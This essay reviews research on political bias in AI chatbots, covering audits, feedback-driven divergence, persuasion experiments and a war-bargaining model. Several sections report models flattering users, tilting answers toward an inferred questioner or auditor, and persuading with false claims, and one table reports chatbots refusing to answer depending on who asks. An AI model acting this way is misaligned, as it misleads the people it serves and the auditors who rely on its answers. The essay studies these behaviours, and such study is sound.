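Elon Musk presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers "woke", and he sometimes corrects it in public. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The version he released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*.

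Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers Truth Search, which relies on the AI search company Perplexity and was not trained from scratch.

Religious groups and governments have advisors too. Magisterium AI answers questions from the documents of the Catholic Church. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and promised it would understand Islamic culture and values. The audits below tested neither. China's rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. DeepSeek's own app avoids questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

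An executive order by President Trump told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models and named "transgenderism" and "systemic racism" among the ideologies to avoid. Brookings looked for signs that mainstream chatbots had moved right under this pressure and found them only in Grok.

### Did the makers get what they promised?

In 2025 the Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a shorter political quiz from Pew. They asked each question three times in fresh conversations and kept the most common answer.

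Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Political Compass, and its answers to Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But Arya changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes jumbled its words, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree".

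Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often on subjects that had little to do with the question. Its answers still scored left of centre on both quizzes, so Truth Social seems to have changed the sources the tool cites but not its answers.

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models for The Washington Post by asking each more than two dozen political questions with a 30-word limit on answers. He sorted the answers by whether they gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek's model was close behind. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory to get its resources.

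In Schaul's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which was reliably conservative in the Brookings study, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context when it discusses politics. That objection is fair, since a 30-word limit forces a model to leave something out, but Gemini covered both sides within the same limit.

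The two tests of Arya most likely produced different results because they accessed it differently. Brookings used Gab's paid chatbot, while Schaul connected to the model directly and supplied his own system prompt, so he may have bypassed some of Gab's instructions. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests, and picking "strongly agree" from a list is a different task from writing an argument. If the system prompt does explain most of the gap, then much of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's instructions rather than from the trained model.

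The models look more alike on political issues outside the United States. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six of them write in Swedish about the issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude and Gemini (both American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) had similar profiles. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text. Grok differed most from the others, on migration, crime and gender. All six were closer to the Social Democrats than to any of the other seven parties in Sweden's parliament.

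### Why the audits disagree

These audits give conflicting results for ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT was the most one-sided model in Schaul's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. Grok's results vary even more. It moved to the right on one of Brookings' two quizzes and came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall describes showing models' answers from the summer of 2025 to a representative sample of Americans, who rated Grok the most left-leaning.

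Some of this is real change, because companies update their models every few months, but much of it comes from the tests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared how models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, with how the models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda. Models that lean left on questionnaires mostly voted with the centre and centre-right parties. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of those where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where it was the conservative vote. Grok would therefore have looked conservative on a test made up only of progressive proposals, and progressive on a test made up only of conservative ones.

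The same study found that 19 leading models agreed with one another on the questionnaire 92.3% of the time on average, more often than politicians within a single Swiss party do.

Another difficulty is that a model may adjust its answers to suit whoever appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models. Their main measure compared the models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70 to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

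When the person asking identified as a conservative Republican in one added sentence, the share fell to between 14 and 43%. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93%. By a finer measure of the distance between answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were adjusting their answers to suit an assumed questioner even when no identity was given. When asked who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked what answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic option 75% of the time. A political scientist who quizzes a chatbot may therefore be partly measuring its prediction of what political scientists think.

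The eightfold gap probably exaggerates the asymmetry, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions out of four has more room to move right than left. A model could also take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in that role. Even so, the six models were at most 7 percentage points apart without any clue about the user, and one sentence about the user moved each of them by at least 28 points. Two people using the same advisor could therefore get answers further apart than one person trying all six.

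### Whom an advisor answers

Most audits give each model a single score, so models that behave very differently can look the same. Suppose three chatbots rate how widely abortion should be legal, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). One refuses to take a position, and the auditor counts that as a 5. Another always argues for a compromise and scores 5. The third gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1, which also averages 5.

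*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) separated these cases in an experiment with 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their politics to six systems through their opinions, without naming a party. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models judged whether each reply took a position and, if so, where it fell on the scale. Timoneda counted a reply that laid out both sides without choosing as a refusal.

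| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average position, from the least to the most liberal for any group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate when it answered |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

On this question the systems do differ, in ways their users would have trouble seeing. GPT told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases but offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of those to everyone else. A liberal who got a refusal from Claude could not have known that a conservative might have got an answer.

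Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to treat the two sides alike, but neither Claude nor GPT did so here. The evidence is stronger for GPT, because Claude's figures come from only 65 answers that took a position. After Timoneda accounted for possible differences between the users Claude answered and those it refused, he could no longer be sure that Claude's positions moved toward those of its users.

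Refusal is a choice by the developers. When Timoneda tested this by having users talk about pineapple on pizza, all six systems moved toward the user's taste, Grok most of all. The choice also varies by subject and over time. On independence for Catalonia, DeepSeek answered most users and leaned toward their views, while Claude refused nearly everyone. On abortion, Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. After a conversation about abortion alone, Grok's answers on gun control also leaned toward the politics it had inferred the user held.

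### How much does ChatGPT adapt to real users?

Timoneda simulated users with scripts that discussed politics for seven turns before asking anything. Real people's chat histories are mostly about work, homework and dinner. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project comes closest to what voters saw, because it sent questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts before the midterms.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without could be chance. The researchers asked each question twice with memory and twice without. Answers from different settings were 0.12 standard deviations further apart than answers from the same setting. The shift of 0.10 toward the user's own party is a separate measure, because memory could also change an answer without favouring the user's side. Memory had the largest effect on the slant of answers about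 the news.

A shift of 0.10 is small. If memory were the only thing separating the answers Democrats and Republicans get, the two groups' answers would be about 0.20 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a Republican would lean more Republican than a randomly chosen answer to a Democrat about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. X's algorithmic feed moved its users by a similar amount, but that experiment measured people's opinions, while the Princeton figure measures the answers. A slightly tilted answer will usually move a reader by less than the tilt.

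There were only two outright endorsements, about one in every 290 answers to questions that asked for voting advice, and both came when memory was on.

Leaning toward the user's side can even make an answer more balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs asked whom to support for the Senate. The judges rated the answer −1.5, on the Democratic side, with memory off and 0 with memory on.

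The average may still understate the effect of personalization. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see the user's name and rough location, so the answers used for comparison were not completely impersonal. The audit covered one company's product over four days, and participants read each answer and could hide parts of it before sharing. The judges were AI models, and Hall found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. A small tilt could also add up for someone who asks about the news every day and gets the same tilt each time.

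Chatbots seem to shift toward the user's views more in longer political conversations. *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI models play users with various politics and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbot moved toward the user's starting view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and the effect was strongest for the most extreme users. These simulated users probably talked about politics far more insistently than most people do, so the Princeton figure is the better guide to typical voters, and the 60 to 90% figure is the better guide to committed partisans.

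### Different opinions or different facts?

The evidence so far suggests that leading AI advisors differ a good deal in how often they get facts wrong, but much less in which facts they accept. This distinction matters because users whose advisors disagree about the death penalty can still have a familiar kind of argument, but if the advisors disagree about who won an election, the users may have no shared facts to argue from.

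For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models practical questions about voting. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 84%. The other four, including Claude and Grok, did so 61% to 66% of the time. About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late, an error that could make supporters of either party miss the vote.

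The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, and the other three chatbots' favoured the left. The study is the best evidence that errors and slant can occur together, though it doesn't show that Grok's errors favoured Republicans.

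Chatbots do better with outright propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR concluded that the chatbots handled the questions surprisingly well. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six systems also kept to their positions on climate change however sceptical the user was. Grok conceded the most to sceptical users.

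Chatbots can divide people over facts without saying anything false. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same fact, and recommended different news sources, depending on the user's inferred politics. One parent might hear that a vaccine's safety is well established, and another that studies so far are reassuring. Both statements could be true, but the second gives a parent more reason to delay vaccination.

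Reference works can do something similar through tone. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in its AI-written rival, Grokipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that seemed to be written by more conservative authors, and this link was about twice as strong in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia did not treat Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political committee more favorably than other Republicans.

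Grokipedia's biographies seem to lean toward the people they describe, much as a chatbot leans toward the person it talks to. A simple bias toward Musk's own politics would have pushed every biography to the right. Grokipedia may instead have picked up the tone of politicians' own statements and of friendly coverage.

Rival advisors also draw on the same web pages, which makes their factual claims more alike, including the false ones. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) presented 36,300 invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI during Japan's election in early 2026. When a voter held left-leaning views, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties took the same positions. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of that recommendation by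 37 to 98 percentage points.

Three companies with different values are unlikely to have chosen this result independently. Miyazaki and Hall trace it to what the models could read. Japan's main newspapers block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, while the Communist Party's website and newspaper are free and open. The models often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. The citations are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

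American chatbots differ in the sources they use, but they also share some. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, found that Grok favoured The New York Times in answers about the Senate races, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, found that chatbots frequently used three tiny new sites whose founders gather nearly all their information with AI. ChatGPT cited one of them, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. If the Ballot Brief gets a candidate's position wrong, people who use different chatbots may all get the same wrong information.

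## Could competition push AI advisors and their users further apart?

The leading AI advisors still mostly agree on the facts, but competition could change that. Sixteenth-century printers who could not beat their rivals on price looked for something different to sell, and AI companies may end up doing the same without planning to.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how competition could push chatbots and their users further apart. Suppose two chatbots start out almost identical, but one is slightly more sympathetic to gun owners. A few more Republicans than Democrats choose it. Its company uses customers' ratings in post-training, so the chatbot gradually learns to give answers Republicans rate highly, on taxes and immigration as well as guns. The rival company now has more Democrats among its customers,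 and their ratings move its chatbot the other way. After a few updates the difference is easy to notice, and more people choose a chatbot based on their politics. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop a "centrifugal alignment spiral".

The loop needs three things to be true. People's politics must affect which AI they use. Feedback from one audience must change a model's answers to questions that audience never rated. And people must notice the resulting differences and choose accordingly. Experiments provide evidence that politics affects which AI people choose and that feedback can change a model broadly, but nobody has yet directly tested whether people respond to the differences that feedback creates.

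### Do people choose an AI by its politics?

In an experiment by many of the same researchers, 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Participants saw either brand names or neutral labels, and either political or general-knowledge questions first. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

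The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accurate answers. Participants still chose along party lines when paid to be right, perhaps because they sincerely expected an AI closer to their own views to be more accurate. Habit mattered too, since 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The published figures imply a rate of about 65% when the labels were neutral and 77% when people could see the names, so part of the loyalty was to the brand.

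People divide more sharply between AI advisors when the advisors' politics are obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) let participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In a population with equal numbers of each group, the left-leaning bot would get two thirds of the users. The right-leaning bot would have the more one-sided audience, with nearly six conservatives for every liberal, so user feedback would push it more strongly toward its audience's views.

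To use the choice experiment in a simulation, Törnberg and colleagues needed a number for how strongly people respond to political fit. They call it α and estimate it as:

α ≈ atanh(g)/d

Here g is the gap between the parties' choices, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which barely changes small numbers. The term d describes how different the models look, with one model closer to the user than the other by 2d on a political scale from −1 to +1. With g = 0.199, atanh(g) is 0.202, and dividing by d = 0.10 gives α = 2.02.

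An α of zero would mean politics played no part in the choice. At α = 2.02, about 60% of people choose the model that is closer to them by 0.2. If the two models were three times as far apart, about 77% would. But the researchers picked plausible values for d instead of measuring it. If the models looked half as different, with d = 0.05, the same choices would give α = 4.03, because people would have to care twice as much about politics to react as strongly to the smaller difference.

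### What one-sided feedback does to a model

Törnberg and colleagues tested how an audience changes a model by training pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. In each pair, one copy's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 Pew survey questions on which the two parties disagree a great deal. Fifty simulated users then marked the answer most popular in their own party as the best and the least popular as the worst. Training made each copy more likely to give the answers its audience liked.

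The researchers tested both copies of each model on 160 questions that neither had seen. The two copies of Qwen, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave different answers to 40.9% of them. The figure was 20.6% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 12.1% for a model from Mistral.

Some of this divergence is chance, since two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ a little. The main experiment had no such pairs for comparison. But chance is a poor explanation for the direction, because in all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that leaned more toward Democrats on average.

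Feedback also affected subjects it did not cover. When the researchers removed every question on one subject, such as foreign policy, from the training and then tested the models on it, Qwen's copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of questions, and the differences followed party lines. Mistral's copies reliably split along party lines only on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's copies diverged, but not consistently along party lines. Similarly, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found that training a model on economics changed its answers about crime.

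The 12 to 41% range overstates the divergence today's market would produce. The choice experiment implies that if people had only two models to choose from, each would have an audience split about 60 to 40. By the researchers' arithmetic, such an audience pulls a model a quarter as hard as one split 90 to 10. Gentler training also cut the divergence to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. More feedback increased it. In an even smaller version of Qwen, the share of different answers rose from 20.6% to 32.9% when the number of simulated users per question increased from 10 to 50.

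The researchers used that smaller model to test a remedy. They replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Two runs with the same settings and no pooling gave 26.9% and 31.9%, so chance can move a result by about five percentage points. The fall to 3.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The remaining 3.8% is probably mostly noise, since both copies were then learning from the same population.

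A company can pool feedback across its own customers fairly easily. But if Democrats mostly use one company's advisor and Republicans another's, the companies would have to coordinate to pool feedback from both groups, for example by agreeing on a shared set of reference data. They have commercial reasons not to, because customer feedback is valuable and a distinct personality helps sell a product. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the shared data should reflect.

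A single model can also serve both sides by giving each different answers. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that labelled each user as a Democrat or a Republican, telling Mistral's model the user's party changed its answers to about 19 to 24% of new questions, compared with only 3 to 4% for Qwen. These are single runs, but the model that diverged least in the main experiment adapted most to the individual user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT already adjusts its answers to the politics it infers, even on unrelated questions. Users who get agreeable answers from a shared advisor have less reason to switch to a rival, but they may still end up with different accounts of the world.

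### Does the gap keep growing?

Törnberg and colleagues put choice and feedback together in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Half of the users cluster around −0.4 on the political scale and half around +0.4. The models start close to the centre with small random differences. In each round every user picks a model, with a preference for those closer to their own views. A model at position z then moves to:

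new z = z + 0.05 × (average view of its users − z) − 0.01 × z

The last term is a weak pull back to the centre, which stands for a company's efforts to keep its model neutral.

Under the standard settings, the models moved steadily apart and their users became more segregated. A model's final position depended almost entirely on where it started (a correlation of 0.97). When the researchers randomly shuffled the feedback among the models, or gave every model the same pooled feedback, most of the divergence disappeared, even though users still chose models based on politics.

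The result depends heavily on α, and the standard simulation uses a value of 4, near the top of the plausible range. The equations show roughly where the balance tips. While differences are small, the users of a model at position z have an average view of about 0.41 × α × z, where 0.41 is the typical user's distance from the centre. The gap between models therefore grows only if:

0.05 × (0.41α − 1) > 0.01

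The models drift apart only if α is more than about 2.9. At 4.03 they drift apart, and at 2.02 they drift back together. The choices of the 1,884 people are therefore compatible with either outcome, depending on how different the four AI systems looked to them. Törnberg and colleagues also find plausible scenarios on both sides of the threshold and say that fragmentation is not inevitable. People's habit of going back to the same AI makes fragmentation more likely.

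A bigger problem is that Törnberg and colleagues, as they acknowledge, have not shown people sorting in response to the differences their training produced. The choice experiment used existing AI systems, some of which have political reputations. Elon Musk's ownership of Grok may have attracted Republicans more than anything Grok wrote. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind test in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies. If people can't tell the copies apart, they can't sort by those differences, and the loop stops.

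Companies also have a reason to resist the loop, because an advisor that appeals to only one party gives up half its market. The three American networks faced the same incentive and sounded alike. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants of AI answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit users. It concludes that companies can build models that keep the trust of people who disagree with one another, though approval fell when the questions used charged wording.

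Some people would welcome a choice of advisors with different politics. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford's Graduate School of Business that this "lowers the stakes", because no company would then seem to be dictating values to everyone. But he also asked whether it is good for people to have an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

### Advisors that aim to please

AI advice can divide people even if every company has the same values. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than its user about some fact and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well off. The second goal gives it a reason to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

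Suppose the evidence shows that a country's tariffs have done moderately badly. A supporter of the tariffs asks how they are going, and the AI calls the results "mixed". An opponent asks the same question and is told they are "a clear failure". If both take the answers at face value, they will disagree more about the facts than the evidence justifies. Egorov and Sonin find that users like these, who underestimate how much the AI slants its answers to please them, can become polarized and even radicalized.

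A more sophisticated supporter knows that the AI softens bad news, so she reads "mixed" as "bad". She avoids the political bias but still learns less, because the AI's answers vary less with the evidence. If it would also have said "mixed" about a disaster, she can't tell whether the news was bad or disastrous. Users who know more to begin with get better, less slanted advice.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the most distorted advice goes to people whose wishes and beliefs differ, such as a supporter of the tariffs who suspects that they have failed. A partisan who wants the tariffs to succeed and believes that they have presumably needs little reassurance. If this is right, an audit should vary what simulated users want and what they believe separately, which most audits of political bias don't do. Egorov and Sonin show that varying them separately can reveal how closely an AI's answers follow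 the evidence, even when the auditor can't change the evidence.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that flattery has to be strong before it drives people apart. Its model has two users who start with different views, and an AI that bases its advice to both on the same evidence but tilts it toward each user's leaning. The gap between the users changes by:

w × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − original gap]

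Suppose the users start 10 apart and give the advice a weight, w, of 0.5. If they expect exactly as much flattery as they get, they allow for it and the gap shrinks by 5. If the AI flatters them by 2 more than they expect, the gap shrinks by 3. It grows only if the unexpected flattery is more than half the original gap. On this account, naive users of a sycophantic AI would usually still move closer together, but by less than they could have.

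People seem to like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when people asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than other humans did. In experiments with real quarrels, people who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right, less willing to make up and more eager to use the model again. These disputes were personal rather than political, but the feedback loop depends on users wanting to come back. A company that trains its advisor on customer satisfaction would reinforce that loop.

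### What balanced summaries could do to the news

Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* that even a perfectly balanced AI advisor could make other media more partisan. In their model, a news producer divides the limited space in each story between information that everyone values, such as what a new law will cost, and information that its own audience particularly cares about. Producers normally include a good deal of general information to win readers who do not share their outlook. But when a reliable AI summary gives those readers the general information, they leave, and the producer writes mainly for the readers whose outlook is closest to its own.

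While the AI's summaries are unreliable, nothing changes. Once they are good enough to be a credible alternative, producers cut their prices to keep their best-matched readers, but no readers leave and the content stays the same. When the summaries become good enough to draw readers away, the content becomes more one-sided, and increasingly so as the AI improves further.

The effect is weaker when more producers compete and when the public cares mostly about general information. Letting the AI personalize its summaries does not remove it. If the AI depends on the producers' own stories, the effect can start earlier, because a producer can make the AI's competing summary worse by leaving general information out of its stories.

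All of this is theory. The model covers product reviews as well as politics, and "polarized" here means more specialized, because producers never move to more extreme positions. Some evidence supports the assumption that readers leave. Liu and Zhu cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. If newspapers did become more specialized in response, this would probably affect AI advisors too, since they draw on the same pages. Chatbots in Japan have already mistaken a Communist Party newspaper for independent journalism because it was free to read.

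### How far can a conversation move someone?

How much rival advisors could divide people depends on how far people let an AI change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation. Grok-3 moved it by 9.1 points. Between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

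The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the claims that changed people's minds were false. Giving the AI personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that an advisor built for a whole party or church could persuade almost as well as one that knew each member.

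The model would not need to be a leading one either, and a small group could afford to train it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, specifically to persuade. They found that its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Votes are harder to move than opinions on single issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate when the AI had argued for that candidate rather than the opponent.

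| Election | Candidate | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters had already firmly made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Facts also mattered, since an AI that argued for Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points from before the conversation to after it, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts and evidence.

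In the American experiment, people changed their preference between the candidates mostly when the AI argued for the other side. When it argued for their own candidate, they became about 2.5 points more likely to vote. If Democrats and Republicans each talked only to an advisor that favored their own side, the conversations that bring opponents closer would become rarer, and the main effect would be higher turnout on both sides. The Canadian results give less support to the turnout effect, since conversations with an AI that favored the person's own side did not significantly raise turnout intentions overall.

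Friendly advisors might also mislead one side more than the other. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the AI's facts were less reliable when it supported right-wing positions, despite instructions to be truthful. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could be different (Nature Asia, 2025).

The most hopeful evidence is about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points larger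 in the other, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern after the researchers found that they had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Their corrected dataset of September 2026 reduces the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 people and still shows a fall of about 20%.

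New experiments by the same team support the finding. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the conversations with 2,193 people, removing one possible cause at a time. In the standard conversations, belief fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other, compared with 1.4 in a control group. It fell by about as much when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate. A single message written for the person reduced belief nearly as much as a whole conversation. The only change that made a large difference was making the AI persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less.

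These results make it less likely that a group with its own advisor would be closed to outside evidence. But the earlier experiment with GPT-4o showed that an AI can raise belief in conspiracies about as well as lower it, so the effect depends largely on whose instructions the advisor follows and whether people ever talk to one that disagrees with them.

A reputation for taking sides may also limit an advisor's reach. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive to those who saw it as politically biased. A partisan advisor would therefore struggle to win over opponents, but this does little to limit its influence on its own users, who may not see it as biased. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Robb Willer calls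 the persuasive effects in his team's studies relatively small, but he still worries about polarization because the messages also reinforced people's existing beliefs.

### More partisan and more polite

The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, first released in January 2026, found that political debate became more partisan but less hostile when many people got the same flattering advisor at once. The drop in toxicity was large, about the difference between a typical comment and one among the mildest fifth.

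The partisan shift occurred because AI-assisted comments echoed the posts they answered. This made liberals' replies to other liberals more liberal and softened their disagreement with conservatives. The first effect was stronger, so the two sides moved apart overall. This happened without competition between a left-wing and a right-wing advisor, so it supports the economists' worry about flattery more than the feedback loop.

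Politeness seems to have spread from person to person. Hostility fell both among allies and between opponents, and even the most active commenters, who showed fewer signs of using AI, became noticeably more civil.

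## Could rival AI advisors lead to war or permanent division?

On Reddit, liberals and conservatives became more polite even as they moved apart. But a government can go to war without hating its enemy if it misjudges that enemy, and leaders ask for advice too. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how such misjudgements can lead to war. He asked why governments that know a war will be costly don't agree on the likely result and skip the fighting.

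Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think A has a 55% chance of winning, A can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from a war and B 45 − 10 = 35. Any split that gives A between 45 and 65 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because a deal saves each side the 10 it would lose by fighting.

Now suppose A puts its own chance at 70%, while B puts A's chance at 40%. A expects 60 from a war and won't accept less. B expects 50, so it offers A at most 50. No split satisfies both. In general, a deal exists only if:

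100 × (A's estimate of A's chance − B's estimate of A's chance) < cost to A + cost to B

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 20.

### What flattering advisors would do

The two governments may have got those numbers from AI advisors. The table assumes that A's true chance is 55% and that each government believes its own advisor.

| What the advisors say about A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Is a deal possible? |
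|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 55% | 45 | 65 | Yes |
| A's says 60%, B's says 50% | 50 | 60 | Yes, but with less room |
| A's says 70%, B's says 40% | 60 | 50 | No |
| Both say 70% | 60 | 80 | Yes |

Mild flattery only narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, but war follows once each advisor exaggerates its own side's chances by more than 10 points. If both advisors make the same mistake, a deal is still possible, though B gives up more than it needed to. Peace therefore depends more on both governments believing forecasts that agree than on those forecasts being right. Advisors don't need different values or makers to cause trouble, since a single sycophantic chatbot could tell A 70% and B 40%.

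Some researchers expect military AI to flatter its users. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) warns that the systems armed forces use to choose targets and plan operations may agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, thinks dictators who distrust their generals may turn to deferential AI that supports the policies they already want.

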